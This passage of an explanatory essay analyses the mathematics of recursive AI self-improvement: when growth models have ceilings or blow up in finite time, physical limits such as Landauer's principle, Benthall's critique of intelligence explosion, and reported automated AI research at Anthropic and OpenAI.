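Different choices of *f* produce very different kinds of growth:

| Rate of improvement | Growth of capability |
|---|---|
| *A*⁻⁹⁹⁹ | Proportional to *t*⁰·⁰⁰¹ |
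| Constant | Linear |
| *A* | Exponential |
| *A* log *A* | An exponential of an exponential |
| *A*² | Infinite after a finite time |
| *A* − *A*²/*K* | Exponential at first, then levels off at *K* |

The first row has no ceiling mathematically, but in the long run each doubling of capability takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as everything before it. Economists often use equations of the form d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, and Ord points out that diminishing returns can never stop growth in such a model. The absence of a ceiling is therefore built into the choice of equation.

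To find out whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time, we can add up the time each small gain takes. The time needed to go from *A*₀ to infinity is

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞.

If capability *A* starts at *A*₀ and grows at rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from *A*₀ to infinity. If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A*₀ = 1, the integral equals 1, so capability is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99, and infinite at time 1. If *f*(*A*) = *A*, the integral is infinite, so growth can continue forever, but capability is finite at every time.

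These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. If each round adds *A*² to *A*, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is extremely fast, but it is finite after every round. Ord therefore adds the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, and proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

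- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Ord credits Ray Solomonoff (1985) with an example in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then finish within four years. If every doubling took at least a day, capability could still grow exponentially, but it would never become infinite.

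The only requirement for a loop to have no ceiling is that its gains add up to infinity. Every round could take a year, and the loop would still eventually pass every level of capability. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can approach zero, because making chips and training models take time. Ord also expects improvement to level off eventually, and outlines one way this could happen. AI first shortens each round, which makes growth faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, and finally it approaches a plateau.

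### A context that keeps growing

*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* appears to offer a more general route to unlimited growth, because its theorems cover any system that feeds its own output back into its context. In each round of what the paper calls a Noise-to-Meaning loop, the system turns random noise and its current context into a new output, then uses that output to update the context.

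According to the first theorem, the loop has no fixed point as long as the noise is random, because each round replaces part of the context with something that depends on a fresh random draw. The lack of a fixed point does not imply growth. In the paper's simplest example, the context is a single bit, and a new random bit replaces it each round. The context keeps changing but never holds more than one bit. If we take the bit's probability distribution as the state, the loop does have a fixed point, because each round leaves the probabilities at one half.

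The second theorem, about growth, assumes that once the context passes a threshold *Γ*, every round increases its size by at least *δΓ*, for some fixed positive *δ*. A context that keeps growing by at least a fixed amount has no size limit, so the theorem's conclusion is nearly the same as its assumption.

The paper tries to justify a minimum gain with the lemma that a standard compression method shortens every non-empty string of bits by at least one bit. No method that allows exact recovery can do this. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones, including the empty string, so at least two of the eight would have to share a compressed version.

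The theorem shows growth in the size of the context, which is not a measure of capability. The experiment fed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model its own output for ten rounds and counted the tokens. With random sampling, the text grew by about 22 tokens per round, to 218. When the model always chose the most likely token, the text levelled off at nine tokens. Nobody tested whether the longer text helped the model answer anything. The paper also proves that the context stays bounded if the model can hold only a fixed amount of text, which is true of real models.

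### Physical limits

Physical limits could rule out some kinds of growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* considers electrical power, cooling, memory and how fast data can move. One of its limits comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a computer using one gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

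The framework limits the rate of improvement to

d*I*/d*t* ≤ *Φ*(*I*) × *φ*(*t*),

where *I* is capability, *φ* is the processing rate that the physical limits allow, and *Φ* describes how the return on processing depends on current capability. It proves that capability cannot become infinite in finite time if *φ* is bounded and *Φ* grows no faster than in proportion to *I*.

This result still allows capability to grow exponentially if *φ* = 1 and *Φ*(*I*) = *I*, from 1 to about 22,000 in ten units of time. The assumption about returns also matters as much as the physics, because a limit on how many bits a computer can process doesn't by itself limit how much each bit can contribute to capability. If *Φ*(*I*) were *I*² instead, the same processing limit would allow capability to become infinite after one unit of time.

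The framework's recommended capability score also has a maximum. For a single task, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of starting loss to current loss, and the loss is assumed to have a positive floor. If the starting loss is four times the floor, the score cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39. Because the score is defined this way, infinite capability is impossible on this scale whatever the power supply.

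### A ceiling far above human ability

A loop can have a ceiling and still produce very large improvements. Suppose human ability counts as 1 and a loop contracts towards 1,000 with a factor of 0.9, so that Banach's theorem applies. A system that starts at the human level reaches about 101 after one round and 522 after seven.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Benthall argues that limits on self-improvement make an intelligence explosion unlikely. The paper responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the rate of growth in intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, which is much slower but still has no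 ceiling.

Benthall then looks at prediction, which many other abilities depend on. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the update more exactly, but not better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
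- **Prior.** It has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without using data.
- **Data.** It can use better data, but it has to get them from its environment.

Benthall concludes that purely algorithmic self-improvement is too limited to cause an intelligence explosion, and that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, neither of which it can supply alone.

The conclusion about an explosion doesn't follow, though, because proving that a limit exists doesn't show where it is. For many problems, perfect accuracy is a very distant limit. To update exactly over every possible program of 100 bits, a system must consider about 10³⁰ programs. AlphaZero's game has a ceiling too, and the program still surpassed every human player. To show that algorithmic improvement must stop near the human level, Benthall would need evidence that human-level systems already use their data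 and hardware almost as well as possible.

Ord lists several limits that might stop improvement, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, the training data, or the particular AI system that starts the process. Any of these could stop a loop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, and two loops could stop at very different levels. For people living through such a process, its speed may matter more than whether it has a limit. As Ord notes, if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if progress eventually levelled off at the same height.

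### AI research is not a closed loop

The AI systems that now help to build their successors receive outside information all the time. *When AI Builds Itself* describes a test that Anthropic runs regularly, in which Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster while still passing a set of checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 across successive versions of Claude. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The measured times depend on the physical machine, so the loop is open even though its goal and checks never change.

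In a longer project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people had closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over a combined 800 hours, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

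Some experiments of this kind could take place inside a closed loop. Training a small network on stored data and scoring it by a fixed rule is a calculation, and a system with the data, the rule and enough computing power could do it without help. But Claude also works on live faults in Anthropic's computer clusters, and its human colleagues correct it and decide what it should do next. The faults, corrections and decisions all provide information that the system didn't have at the start.

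OpenAI's research also depends on people and experiments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Researchers use coding agents to write code and run experiments, often several at a time.

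These companies also keep adding computing power, which changes their update maps in ways unrelated to information. So a proof that closed loops have a ceiling would not apply to them. Their progress could still level off for other reasons. Anthropic mentions the supply of chips and electricity, and the possibility that more data and computing power alone cannot produce good research judgement.
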